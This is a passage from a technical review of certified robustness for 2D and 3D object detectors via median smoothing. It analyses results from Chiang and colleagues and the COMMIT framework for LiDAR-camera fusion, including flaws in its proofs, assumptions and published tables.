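Smoothing reduced the AP by about a third with the denoiser and by about four fifths without it. The smoothed scores are probably slightly too low, because a curve drawn from five cutoffs misses some of the area.

The loss is almost entirely in recall. On the first 500 test images at a cutoff of 0.8, precision rose slightly, from 88.3% to 89.1%, while recall fell from 38.3% to 16.1%. The remaining boxes are reliable because at least half of the noisy copies support them, but many real objects don't get that much support. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 raised recall to 25.0%, which recovered less than half of the loss, and reduced precision to 71.2%.

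Certified scores depend strongly on the size of the attack. The next table shows the results for the same 500 images, again with a cutoff of 0.8.

| Radius | Certified precision (%) | Certified recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | 41.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.36 | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 15.8 | 6.8 |

Precision falls faster than recall because a stronger attack could fill more of the empty slots. Dividing recall by precision shows that the largest possible number of boxes is 1.75 times the normal number at a radius of 0.36 and 2.4 times at 0.50.

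According to the paper, the method certifies over two thirds of the predicted boxes. That fits the result at a radius of 0.25, where certified recall is 67% of clean recall, but at the main setting of 0.36 it is only 57%.

Chiang and colleagues also smoothed Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two slower detectors that first propose regions and then classify them. The figures are percentages for the full test set of 5,000 images.

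| Base detector | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.8 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 11.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.6 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.5 | 25.1 | 17.4 | 10.9 |

They read this as another case of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The R-CNN detectors find more objects on clean images than YOLOv3, but their certified recall is nearly the same. Most of the difference is in certified precision, so the main weakness of these detectors is the number of extra boxes that an attack might create.

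Chiang and colleagues adapted DAG, a known attack on detectors, to the smoothed YOLOv3. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, far less than the certificates allow, and they concluded that the certified bounds are probably quite loose. One likely reason is that every edge is bounded separately. However, the attack took only 20 steps, and it estimated the direction of each step roughly, from five noisy copies, while the model combines 2,000. A stronger attack would probably have done more damage, so the true worst-case scores could be well above the certified scores and still well below the clean ones.

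### How much the matching matters

The choice of bins and sorting order changes the results a lot, even with the same detector, noise and denoiser. The AP values in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that Chiang and colleagues report at the five cutoffs.

| Bins | Sorted by | AP (%) | Certified AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Confidence | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| None | Location | 21.5 | 1.2 |
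| Label | Confidence | 25.3 | 2.7 |
| Label | Location | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| Location | Confidence | 27.5 | 3.2 |
| Location | Location | 28.9 | 2.7 |
| Both | Confidence | 30.3 | 4.0 |
| Both | Location | 32.0 | 4.2 |

Sorting by location gives a higher AP than sorting by confidence in every case. Noise changes the confidence of a box but hardly changes its location, so two similar cars can easily swap places in a list sorted by confidence. Sorting by location also gives a higher certified AP, except when the bins are based on location alone, where sorting by confidence works better. Chiang and colleagues suspect that bins and sorting help most when they use different information.

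A NeurIPS reviewer of *Detection as Regression* (2020) objected that the first version of these comparisons used only the first 500 images and that the sampling error was larger than the differences between sorting methods. The objection was reasonable, since at a cutoff of 0.8 the best arrangement has a recall of 16.1% on those 500 images and 20.9% on the full set. Another reviewer considered the certification rates too low for practical use, which the paper concedes.

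### Noise and matching as causes of the loss

Smoothing YOLOv3 without the denoiser lowers its AP by 39.2 points. Adding the denoiser recovers 22.6 of those points, so noise causes at least 58% of the loss, either directly or by making boxes harder to match.

Tests without smoothing suggest that the true share is higher. Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, ran newer detectors on single noisy MS-COCO photographs. At the fourth of five noise levels, which the benchmark's code sets at σ = 0.26, AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 51.2% to 11.4% for YOLO-World and from 42.9% to 16.5% for OWL-ViT. YOLO-World lost 78% of its AP with no boxes to match, compared with 80% for the smoothed YOLOv3 without a denoiser. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but noise alone can evidently cause a loss of that size.

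Matching matters much more with the denoiser. The crudest method, which sorts boxes by confidence and uses no bins, loses 31.1 points compared with the unsmoothed detector. Better matching recovers 14.4 of those points (46%) without changing the noisy images.

The remaining 16.6 points can't be divided between the two causes because Chiang and colleagues do not report YOLOv3's AP on single denoised copies. The causes also overlap, because when the detector misses a box in a noisy copy, the boxes after it shift into the wrong slots.

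### Developments since 2020

Other researchers have used median smoothing for tasks with a fixed number of outputs, where matching is unnecessary. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies it to image quality scores. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies it to the predicted paths of pedestrians and adds a denoiser before the predictor.

The mean has also become more useful than it was in 2020. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the range of the output with its variance over the noisy copies. If s is the standard deviation of those outputs, their certified radius for a tolerated shift T in the mean is

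R = σ√(ln(1 + T²/s²))

For the earlier edge with s = 5 pixels, an attack of size 0.36 can shift the mean by at most 13.2 pixels. The old bound allowed a shift of 255 pixels in the middle of the photograph, and median smoothing allows 7.2. Zhang and Frank tighten their bound further by measuring how steeply the smoothed output changes around the input. If the base model is linear, this lowers the limit for the mean to 7.2 pixels, the same as for the median. They tested the method on a network that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits, so how well it works for boxes is unknown.

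A 2024 method, α-smoothing, compromises between the mean and the median by discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest outputs and averaging the rest. Discarding none gives the mean, and discarding nearly all gives the median. Figueiredo and colleagues first group the outputs into clusters and then apply α-smoothing within each cluster, so that distinct predictions stay separate. In a simulation where a drone could pass obstacles by several routes, this reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. Clustering could in principle replace the fixed bins for boxes, but their experiments cover only movement and control.

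*Center Smoothing* (2021) compares whole outputs using a chosen measure of distance and returns the one with the smallest median distance to the others, so it doesn't combine coordinates from different outputs. With a suitable distance between lists of boxes, it would need no slots. The certificate would then limit how much the list as a whole can change, which may not be enough to guarantee that a particular car stays on it.

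A simpler approach is to certify a yes-or-no statement about the list. *TrajRS* (2026) does this for models that predict several possible paths for a pedestrian. For each noisy copy of the input, it checks whether the best predicted path, or every predicted path, stays within a set distance of the true one. It then certifies the answer with the usual formula for classifiers. The same approach could certify the statement "some box overlaps this car with an IoU of at least 0.5". But checking that statement requires the car's true position, so the method can measure a detector's robustness on a test set but can't certify detections on the road, where the true position is unknown.

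Most work on detectors themselves has addressed a different problem from smoothing a full list of boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies detection against patches that hide objects from the detector. It runs the detector on partly masked images and merges the boxes it finds. Its score measures how much of the true object the merged box covers, so a box that is far too large can still pass. *COMMIT* (2024), which covers systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, avoids matching boxes by using only the vehicle box with the highest confidence. Neither result is comparable with the certified AP of 4.18%. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, July 2026) still described certified defences for object detection as at an early stage.

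The 2020 results probably understate what the same method could achieve now, because the denoiser was weak by current standards. It came from the 2020 study by Salman and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues later far surpassed that study's classifier results by using a diffusion model and a stronger classifier. Median smoothing accepts any denoiser and any base detector, so a diffusion model and a stronger detector could be used for boxes without changing the proof.

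## How is a smoothed 3D detector built?

Median smoothing bounds any number that a detector outputs, including the seven numbers of a 3D box. By itself, it does not handle two sensors with different units, a car that turns or moves as a whole, or the overlap of boxes that can rotate. *COMMIT*, by Huang, Chu and colleagues, extends it to handle all three. The final version appeared in 2025, and the 2024 preprint contains the proofs and pseudocode.

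The method covers detectors that use LiDAR, a camera, or both (sensor fusion). Huang and colleagues describe it as the first certification framework for fusion systems. *MMCert*, also from 2024, makes a similar claim for models with several kinds of input, but its claim concerns attacks that change each input by a bounded amount.

### From noisy copies to one box

The smoothed detector works as follows:

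1. Before use, retrain the ordinary detector on inputs with Gaussian noise.
2. Make n noisy copies of the camera image and the LiDAR scan. The noise level is σx for every pixel value and σp for every point coordinate.
3. Run the detector on each copy.
4. From each output, keep only the vehicle box with the highest confidence, which should belong to the vehicle ahead.
5. Return the median of the n confidence scores and, separately, the median of each of the seven box numbers.

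These steps don't depend on the detector's design. Huang and colleagues apply them to SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, to MonoCon, which uses only a camera, and to three fusion detectors: CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net. CLOCs, for example, combines candidate boxes from SECOND with those from an image detector. A detector with one sensor needs only the noise for that sensor.

The method calculates two certificates separately, so a scene can pass one and fail the other. The detection certificate guarantees that the smoothed confidence stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.8. This is much stricter than the cutoffs of 0.10 or 0.15 that Chandorkar and colleagues give for planning software. The IoU certificate guarantees that the smoothed box keeps at least a given overlap with the true box, such as 0.5. Neither certificate limits the number of false boxes that an attack could create elsewhere.

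The pseudocode has no rule for a noisy copy in which the detector finds no vehicle. Zero would be the natural value for the confidence, and infinity would work for the box numbers, as it does for empty slots when detecting objects in photographs.

### Separate noise for each sensor

An attack on a fusion detector can change the image and the scan at once. Let Mx be the ℓ2 norm of the change to the image and Mp that of the change to the scan. After the attack, the q-th percentile of any output must lie between two percentiles of the original outputs:

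lower percentile = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − e)

upper percentile = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + e)

e = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)

For the median, q is 0.5. Suppose an attack changes the image by 0.1 and the scan by 0.075, and both noise levels are 0.25. Then e = √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the old outputs. If the estimates of the car's centre from the noisy copies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm along some direction, the attack can move the median by at most 5 cm along that direction.

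The proof only needs a change of units. Dividing every pixel value by σx and every point coordinate by σp gives all the noise a standard deviation of 1, so the image and the scan together form one long input with ordinary Gaussian noise. Squared coordinate changes add up, so the attack has norm e in the new units. The lemma for median smoothing with σ = 1 then gives the two percentiles. A fixed conversion in front of the detector restores the old units, so the detector receives the same inputs as before.

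A single noise level for both sensors would have to suit both pixel brightness and distances in space. Separate levels let the designer add less noise to the more sensitive sensor, but this widens the bounds. In the example, halving σp raises e to 0.72 and moves the bounds out to the 24th and 76th percentiles. The published experiments set σx and σp to the same value, either 0.25 or 0.5, so they do not test different levels for the two sensors.

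### Covering a car that turns or moves

*COMMIT* assumes an attacker who chooses the rotation of the car ahead around its vertical axis, or its distance. Either can change the scan a lot. For example, if the scanner sees only the rear of a car with the dimensions of SECOND's template, all the visible points lie about 2 m from the car's centre. A turn of 30 degrees moves each point by about 1 m, so the total change across 1,000 points has an ℓ2 norm of 33 m. Certificates with σp = 0.25 cover only much smaller changes.

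The solution is to divide the turn into small steps, as TPC does for some deformations of single objects. Huang and colleagues use steps of 0.1 degrees for turns and 1 cm for changes in distance. Over one 0.1-degree step, each of the 1,000 points moves 3.5 mm, so the norm is 0.11 m. With σp = 0.25 and no camera, e is 0.44, and the median for any angle within the step lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles at the start of the step. A 1 cm shift of the same points has a norm of 0.32 m, so at σp = 0.5 the percentiles are the 26th and 74th.

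For each step, the certification program

- takes the image and the scan at the start and at the end of the step, and calculates Mx and Mp between them,
- runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the inputs at the start, and
- reads off the lower and upper bounds for the confidence and the box.

Every angle in the range falls within some step, so the lowest confidence bound and the lowest IoU bound over all steps hold for the whole range. A range of ±30 degrees takes 600 steps, and a range of distances from 10 to 15 m takes 500.

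The true box turns with the car, so each step's bounds must be compared with the true box for that step. This is implicit in the pseudocode. The true box also moves slightly within a step, but a 1 cm shift changes the IoU by only about 0.005.

*COMMIT* adds noise to pixels and points rather than to the angle, so a single smoothed detector can be certified against turns, shifts and other movements. It also needs only the transformed inputs, which a driving simulator can produce, and no formula for how the image changes when the car turns. According to Huang and colleagues, the earlier framework *TSS* (2021), which certifies models against changes such as rotation, does need such a formula.

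The certificates apply only to test scenes, because they require 600 versions of the scene and the true box, neither of which is available on the road. They measure, before a detector goes into use, how well it handles turned and shifted cars.

The step method could also cover some tampering with the scan. If an attacker turns the car and also changes the scan by up to r, the distance from the start of the step is at most Mp + r, so Mp + r can replace Mp in the formula. The published certificates set r to zero, so they cover the choice of angle or distance but not an additional laser attack.

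### Dividing the error rate

Each bound comes from random samples and may be wrong. Huang and colleagues aim for 95% confidence in the whole certificate, so they divide the 5% error rate by the number of steps. With 600 steps, each bound can have at most about a 0.008% chance of being wrong.

The stricter error rate has little effect on the bounds. For e = 0.5, the lower bound should be the 31st percentile, or roughly the 309th of 1,000 sorted values. To be confident enough that the bound holds, the program has to use about the 254th. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 cm, this raises the limit on how far the median can move from 5 cm to 6.6 cm. The sample size also limits e. If e is above about 2.35, even the smallest of 1,000 values is not a safe lower bound, and the step gets no certificate.

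Dividing the error rate by the number of steps is enough for the detection certificate, which uses one lower bound per step. The IoU certificate uses 14 bounds, a lower and an upper one for each of the seven box numbers, and the pseudocode does not divide the error rate among them. The permitted errors add up to 14 × 5% = 70%, so the argument proves only 30% confidence instead of 95%. The actual confidence is probably much higher, because errors in the 14 bounds tend to occur together and most bounds have some slack. Dividing by 14 as well would fix this with little change to the results, moving the lower bound from about the 254th value to the 245th and the limit in the example from 6.6 cm to 6.9 cm.

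### A lower bound on 3D overlap

The percentiles give an interval for each box parameter. The next step is to find the lowest IoU with the true box that any combination of values in these intervals could give. For a 2D box in an image, checking both ends of each edge's interval is enough. This doesn't work for a box that can rotate, because the heading with the lowest IoU may lie between the ends of its interval.

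Huang and colleagues therefore calculate a value that the IoU cannot fall below:

IoU ≥ smallest possible intersection / largest possible union

For a fixed centre and heading, a larger box has a larger intersection and union with the true box. The intersection is therefore smallest at the smallest width, height and length in the intervals, and the union is largest at the largest values.

The intersection is a height times an area on the ground. The height is simple. If the true box and the predicted one have heights h and h′, and their centres differ vertically by v, they share a height of

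min(h, h′, (h + h′)/2 − v)

or zero if this is negative. The largest v in the interval gives the smallest shared height.

For the area on the ground, the method draws a region that contains every possible position of the box. It first finds a rectangle for each of the four corners that covers all the places the corner could reach. It then takes the convex hull of the four rectangles, which is the shape a rubber band would form around them. Any part of the predicted box that lies outside the true box must lie in the part of the hull outside the true box. So

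area shared ≥ w′l′ − (area of the hull outside the true box)

where w′ and l′ are the width and length of the predicted box. The union then follows from the two volumes minus the intersection, calculated with the largest dimensions.

The bound is valid but loose because the hull extends beyond the true box on all sides at once, while any single box can do so on only some sides. The table shows the effect for a 3.9 by 1.6 m car facing straight ahead. The intervals are centred on the true values, and any parameter not listed in the table is set to its true value.

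| Uncertainty in the box | Lowest IoU that can occur | Bound from the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Centre ±10 cm, forwards and sideways | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Centre ±20 cm, forwards and sideways | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Heading ±5° | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Heading ±10° | 0.80 | 0.34 |

When the centre is uncertain by 20 cm, every possible box meets an IoU threshold of 0.5, but the certificate fails. At this threshold, the certificate based on the hull holds only up to an uncertainty of about 18 cm, while the true limit is 41 cm. A low certified IoU can therefore come from the geometry of the proof as well as from the detector. Searching the possible centres and headings more finely could recover much of the difference without changing the detector or the noise.

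### Slips in the printed proofs and pseudocode

The published text contains errors that need correcting before the method is reused. Several lines in the proof of the two-sensor bound reverse the inequality and the sign, although the theorem is correct. The theorem for the steps allows the closest step for the image to differ from the closest step for the scan, but the proof needs one step that is close for both. This causes no problem in practice because the program measures both distances from the same starting point.

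Two errors in the pseudocode could affect the certificates. The pseudocode calculates the largest union from the vertical position nearest to the true box, but the theorem requires the farthest, so the resulting IoU bound can be slightly too high. It also appears to choose the positions in the sorted list from the wrong tail of the binomial distribution. This is probably a misprint, because for very short steps it would put the lower bound above the median, which the experimenters would have noticed.

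### What happens within a step?

The program compares inputs only at the two ends of a step, but the attacker can choose any angle in between. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that if a step is short enough, no two inputs within it are farther apart than the inputs at its ends. They call this the fine-partition assumption.

They say this is hard to prove, but support it with an experiment. They plotted the ℓ2 distance between the images for random pairs of angles or distances within short intervals. In the six scenes they show, the images at the two ends of the interval were always the farthest apart.

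The experiment supports the assumption but leaves two gaps. It tested rotation intervals only up to 0.06 degrees, while the certificates use steps of 0.1 degrees. Shifts don't have this problem, because the test went up to 7 cm and the certificates use steps of 1 cm. The larger gap is that the experiment measured only images, so it does not support the certificates for SECOND, which uses only scans.

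The assumption could fail if a detail appears and disappears within one step, such as a reflection that flashes across a window. The images at the start and end of the step would then look alike, but an image between them would differ.

The assumption that the largest distance within a step is the one between its ends can fail, depending on how the scan changes. It is easy to prove if the same points move with the car. When the car turns by an angle t, a point at distance d from the axis moves by 2d·sin(t/2), which increases with t up to half a turn. When the car shifts, every point moves by exactly the length of the shift, so the distance again increases with the motion.

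A real scanner sends out its beams in fixed directions, so its points do not move with the car. As the car turns, a beam that hit its edge passes it and hits whatever lies behind. If that is a wall 10 m farther away, the point jumps by 10 m, however small the turn. With σp = 0.25, this one point increases e to 40, above the ceiling of 2.35.

### The distance between two scans

An even more basic problem is that *COMMIT* doesn't fully define how to calculate Mp. It writes Mp as an ordinary ℓ2 distance between scans, which requires both scans to have the same number of points and their points to be paired. But it describes a scan as N unordered points, and gives no rule for pairing them or for comparing scans with different numbers of points.

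When two point clouds have the same number of points, pairing the points to minimize total distance is reasonable if the detector ignores their order. Schuchardt and Günnemann do this for single objects. When the numbers differ, Gaussian smoothing gives no guarantee. Storing one distance per laser beam would keep the number of coordinates fixed, at least if every beam returns a value, but it would not remove the jumps at the edges of the car.

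The experiments did certify SECOND against some turns, which would be impossible if scans jumped as described. The simulator may have turned a fixed set of points, or the calculation of Mp may have left the jumps out. The paper does not say which. In the first case, the certificates are valid for those artificial scans but not for what a scanner would record. In the second, the proof does not cover the attack. Either problem would also affect the certificates for fusion detectors, which use the same LiDAR scans.

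### Medians of separate box numbers

As with photographs, taking the median of each number separately can produce a box that the detector did not return for any copy. The guarantee still holds for this box because the proof treats each number separately.

The loss is larger in the bounds. LiDAR measures the rear of the car ahead well but often cannot measure the car's length. If the detector predicts a longer car from a noisy copy, it also places the centre farther away. Suppose the copies give lengths from 3.5 to 4.3 m and centres from 11.75 to 12.15 m, with the rear at 10 m in every box. The separate intervals also allow the longest car with the nearest centre, which would put the rear at 9.6 m. The IoU bound has to include that box even though no copy produces one close to it. Smoothing the position of the rear instead of the centre would avoid this particular problem.

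Headings cause a different problem because *COMMIT* represents them as numbers from 0 to 2π, which puts the nearly identical headings of 1 and 359 degrees at opposite ends of the scale. If half of the copies return 1 degree and half return 359, these values become the lower and upper bounds. The bounds are still correct, but they allow the box to face any direction, so the IoU certificate is lost.

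The median can also give the wrong heading. If 40% of the copies return 1 degree, 40% return 359 degrees and 20% confuse front and back and return 180 degrees, the median is 180 degrees. The smoothed detector would report a car facing backwards, although only a fifth of the copies did. The error would not show up in the IoU, because a box rotated by 180 degrees fills the same space.

Whether this affected the experiments depends on which direction counts as zero, and the preprint is inconsistent. In its theorem, a heading of zero points straight ahead, which puts the car in front exactly at the break. In its pseudocode, zero points sideways, so the same car is a quarter turn from the break and a 30-degree turn does not reach it. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they avoided the problem. When a detector handles traffic from every direction, some road users will always be near the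 break. Smoothing the sine and cosine of the heading instead would remove the break, but the IoU bound would need some changes.

### One vehicle at a time

*COMMIT* avoids matching boxes, but as a result it certifies only one vehicle per scene. In the pseudocode, the confidence score is the highest among all boxes with the right label, wherever they are. A high-confidence box around a parked car would therefore count as a detection of the car ahead.

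The test scenes have a single vehicle in front, some with pedestrians or buildings, so the rule causes no problems there. In a street with two similar cars, the rule would pick one car in some copies and the other car in others. The bounds on the position would then stretch from one car to the other, as they do for mismatched boxes in a photograph.

Huang and colleagues call the extension to several objects straightforward and refer to the box matching of Chiang and colleagues. The proof extends easily, but the accuracy may not carry over, since certified AP on photographs depended heavily on the matching rule. Driving scenes also contain distant pedestrians and cyclists, which are harder to match because the detector will miss them in many noisy copies.

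### How much noise is 0.25?

The paper gives no unit for σp. In one place it calls 0.25 and 0.5 variances, but its formulas use them as standard deviations. The noise levels are most likely 25 and 50 cm, because the paper gives distances to the car in metres, as is usual for driving point clouds. If the program rescaled the coordinates before adding noise, the true levels would differ.

This noise is large relative to SECOND's original voxels, which measure only 0.2 by 0.2 by 0.4 m. The table shows how many points would stay in their own voxel if they started at random positions within it.

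| σp | Average movement of a point | Points that stay in their voxel |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 4 cm | 77% |
| 25 cm | 40 cm | 5% |
| 50 cm | 80 cm | 0.8% |

At both noise levels in the experiments, the noise moves nearly every point into a different voxel. The points on the flat rear of a car scatter into a loose cloud, so the detector has to be retrained to recognise cars in that form. *COMMIT* does not state the voxel size of its retrained SECOND. With smaller voxels, even fewer points would stay in their original voxel.

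A car with many points can still be located in a noisy scan because the errors average out. At σp = 25 cm, the mean position of 200 points has an error of about 1.8 cm in each direction. A distant pedestrian might return only 10 points, which raises the error to 8 cm, and the noise probably removes any sign of the pedestrian's shape. The single nearby vehicle in the test scenes is therefore among the easiest objects to detect in noisy scans.

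Certificates against turns and shifts may not need this much noise. The percentiles depend only on the ratio of Mp to σp, and for points that move together, Mp shrinks in proportion to the step. Steps of 0.01 degrees with σp = 2.5 cm therefore give the same percentiles as steps of 0.1 degrees with σp = 25 cm. Certification would take ten times as many detector runs, but the smoothed detector would need no more runs when deployed. Taking the noisy copies at the middle of each step instead of its start would halve the distances without adding noise or detector runs.

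The published tests suggest there is room to lower the noise. When Huang and colleagues tripled the number of steps for turns of up to 10 degrees without changing the noise, none of the certified scores changed, so the number of steps was not limiting the certificates. They also tried more noise for turns, raising both levels from 0.25 to 0.5, but did not try less. Lower noise should bring clean accuracy closer to that of the ordinary detector, but it would also smooth out fewer of the detector's errors at particular angles and leave little protection against an attacker who tampers with the scan itself.

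## What have experiments on 3D detectors measured?

*COMMIT* appears to be the only published study to smooth a 3D detector and measure the result. Its scenes are simulated, and each has one vehicle ahead to detect. Nobody seems to have reported the clean AP of a smoothed 3D detector on KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo. Later work on certified robustness for point clouds, such as that of Zhou and colleagues in 2025, still classifies single objects.

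Several benchmarks measure how well ordinary detectors perform when random noise is added to driving scans. They show how noise affects a base detector, though they don't involve smoothing.

### Simulated scenes with one car ahead

Huang and colleagues generated their data with CARLA, a driving simulator. They used 3,500 frames from one simulated town for training and 1,500 for testing. All five detectors reached an AP of 100% for cars in the simulator. On real KITTI data, the four that use LiDAR reach between 78% and 86%, and MonoCon, which uses only a camera, reaches 19%. The simulated task is much easier, so noise that would lower a detector's accuracy on real data may not lower it in the simulator.

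For the attacks, they built 62 scenes in which the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way, and 62 in which it stands 10 to 15 m away. They stopped at 15 m because all the models performed much worse by that distance. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 15 m in about a second.

The 62 scenes reuse 15 places in the town, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. Each scene counts for 1.6 percentage points of the score. If the scenes were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The true margin is wider because scenes from the same place resemble one another.

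The study reports two scores:

- Det@80 is the share of scenes in which the detector's confidence in the car stays above 0.8 over the whole range of angles or distances.
- AP@50 is the share of scenes in which the IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 over the whole range.

Despite its name, AP@50 is not an average precision here. It has no precision-recall curve and does not count false boxes.

The attack tries every angle in steps of 0.01 degrees, or every distance in steps of 1 mm, and keeps the worst result. The certificates use 1,000 noisy copies per step and also cover the angles or distances between steps.

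### Results for turns and distances

The table gives the percentage of scenes that pass for turns of up to 30 degrees, with σ = 0.25. "Vanilla" is the ordinary detector and "smoothed" is the smoothed one, both under attack. The table omits MVX-Net because its published figures contradict one another.

| Detector | Det@80, vanilla | Det@80, smoothed | Det@80, certified | AP@50, vanilla | AP@50, smoothed | AP@50, certified |
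|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 32.3 | 80.6 | 75.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 51.6 | 54.8 | 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 3.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 98.4 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing helps CLOCs a lot for turns of 30 degrees but hurts it for smaller ones. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the ordinary CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene, while the smoothed version did so in only half of them. At 30 degrees, the ordinary detector's share fell to 3.2% of scenes, and the smoothed one's stayed at 50%.

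Part of the gain may come from training, because only the smoothed detectors were trained on noisy inputs. The study did not test a noise-trained detector that runs once, without a median, which would be needed to isolate the effect of smoothing.

The certified confidence is close to the confidence under attack, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the bounds are tight. The bounds for boxes are much looser. At 25 degrees, the smoothed SECOND passes AP@50 in 96.8% of scenes under attack but is certified in none of them. At 10 degrees, FocalsConv passes in every scene under attack but is also certified in none. The convex hull in the IoU proof, which allows for boxes that no detector would return, probably explains part of this gap.

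The paper's introduction gives a certified detection rate of 100% and a certified IoU rate of 53.23% for turns of up to 30 degrees, but these rates come from two different detectors. FocalsConv has certified confidence in all scenes but no certified boxes. CLOCs has certified boxes in 53.2% of scenes and certified confidence in only 50%. Since the two certificates are separate, CLOCs has both in at most 50% of scenes, and the share could be far lower.

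The detectors rank differently when the car's distance varies. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 over the full range from 10 to 15 m in 83.9% of scenes, compared with 64.5% without smoothing, and 61.3% of scenes had a certificate. FocalsConv, which had the best confidence scores for turns, scored zero with and without smoothing. Huang and colleagues suspect that FocalsConv depends heavily on the camera image.

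They conclude that detectors with two sensors are more robust than those with one. In every test but one, the best certified score belongs to a detector that uses both sensors. The exception is the test with turns of up to 20 degrees, where SECOND, which uses only lidar, has certified boxes in all scenes and CLOCs, which uses both sensors, has them in 69.4%. Not every two-sensor detector outperforms the single-sensor ones, since CLOCs also has a lower certified Det@80 for turns of 30 degrees than MonoCon, which uses only a camera.

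### Doubling the noise

The appendix repeats the turning test with σ = 0.5. The next table compares the two noise levels for SECOND and CLOCs. Det@50 uses a confidence threshold of 0.5, and AP@80 uses an IoU threshold of 0.8.

| Detector and score | Turns up to | Vanilla | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, Det@50 under attack | 10° | 100 | 100 | 58.1 |
| SECOND, Det@50 certified | 10° | – | 100 | 33.9 |
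| SECOND, AP@80 under attack | 10° | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CLOCs, Det@80 under attack | 10° | 100 | 88.7 | 96.8 |
| CLOCs, Det@80 under attack | 30° | 3.2 | 50.0 | 95.2 |
| CLOCs, Det@80 certified | 30° | – | 50.0 | 79.0 |

More noise made SECOND less confident and its boxes less precise, while CLOCs became more robust. Doubling σ halves the size of each step relative to the noise, which moves the bounding percentiles closer to the median and makes certification easier. It also changes the detector's outputs, because each noise level has its own trained network and the noisy copies are harder to interpret. For SECOND's confidence, the harm from worse outputs was greater than the benefit of tighter percentiles.

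CLOCs also improved under attack, and the percentiles don't affect that result. Wider noise may have evened out the dips in confidence at particular angles, or the network trained at σ = 0.5 may have happened to turn out better. The data can't separate these explanations because there was only one network per noise level.

In Huang and colleagues' results, the effect of more noise seems to depend more on the detector than on the size of the attack. They describe a trade-off in which more noise may hurt when the car turns a little and help when it turns a lot. But even at 30 degrees, doubling the noise lowers SECOND's certified Det@50 from 62.9% to 21.0%. With the same doubling at 10 degrees, CLOCs loses only one certified scene at the 0.8 threshold.

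### Lower confidence

AP@50 uses the vehicle box with the highest confidence, however low, so it can stay high even when the detector's confidence is too low to report the car. With σ = 0.25 and turns of up to 20 degrees, smoothing raised CLOCs' AP@50 from 88.7% to 98.4% but cut its Det@80 from 100% to 50%. The gap was wider for SECOND, whose smoothed boxes were accurate in every scene over the same range of turns, although its confidence fell below 0.8 somewhere in every scene.

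Smoothing explains only part of SECOND's low score. Even the ordinary SECOND kept its confidence above 0.8 in just 19.4% of scenes according to the main table, and in none according to the appendix. The drop in Det@50 from 100% to 58.1% at σ = 0.5 is better evidence that noise lowers the detector's confidence.

With a lower cutoff of 0.2, SECOND detects the car in these scenes over the full range of turns at both noise levels. But a lower cutoff also lets through more false boxes, which *COMMIT* doesn't count. The detector's confidence in a distant pedestrian is low to begin with and could fall below even 0.2.

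The scale of the confidence score is partly arbitrary. A designer could add a final step that turns every confidence of 0.5 into 0.8 and rescales the others without changing their order. Percentiles would also keep their order, so every certificate for Det@50 would become one for Det@80, and SECOND's certified score for turns of up to 10 degrees at σ = 0.25 would rise from 0% to 100%, even though the detector had not improved. A test of whether noise does real harm has to compare the confidence of true boxes with that of false ones, as ordinary AP does.

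### Errors in the published tables

The tables include a "Benign" column for performance without an attack. It shows 100% for every detector at every threshold and both noise levels, although the appendix lists a loss of normal accuracy among the method's limitations. The column probably describes the unsmoothed detectors, which had also scored 100% on the test frames. If so, the study never measures the clean accuracy of a smoothed detector.

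The other columns still limit the size of the loss. Every range of turns includes the car's normal heading, so a smoothed detector's clean score is at least as high as its score under attack. FocalsConv therefore lost nothing on either measure in these scenes, and SECOND lost nothing on AP@50. CLOCs lost at most 11.3 points on Det@80 at σ = 0.25 and 3.2 points at σ = 0.5. SECOND lost at most 41.9 points on Det@50 at σ = 0.5, but its Det@80 score under attack was zero, which gives no limit on the loss for that measure.

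For MVX-Net, the main table lists a certified Det@80 of 99.71% for rotations of 30 degrees and a score under attack of 93.55%. The certified score is a guaranteed minimum, so it cannot be higher than the score under attack. It also cannot be a share of 62 scenes, since 61 scenes make 98.39% and 62 make 100%. The table's figures match the appendix's results for σ = 0.5, although the paper's text gives σ = 0.25 for this test.

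The appendix's own row for MVX-Net at σ = 0.25 is no better, with 3.2% under attack and 50.0% certified. The scores under attack are identical to the unsmoothed detector's at every range, which suggests a copying error. The 2024 preprint of *COMMIT* tested only the other four detectors, so MVX-Net was added later.

MonoCon has a similar problem. At σ = 0.5, its smoothed and unsmoothed scores match to the last digit in every row, for both turns and distances, which is hardly credible for a network retrained on heavy noise.

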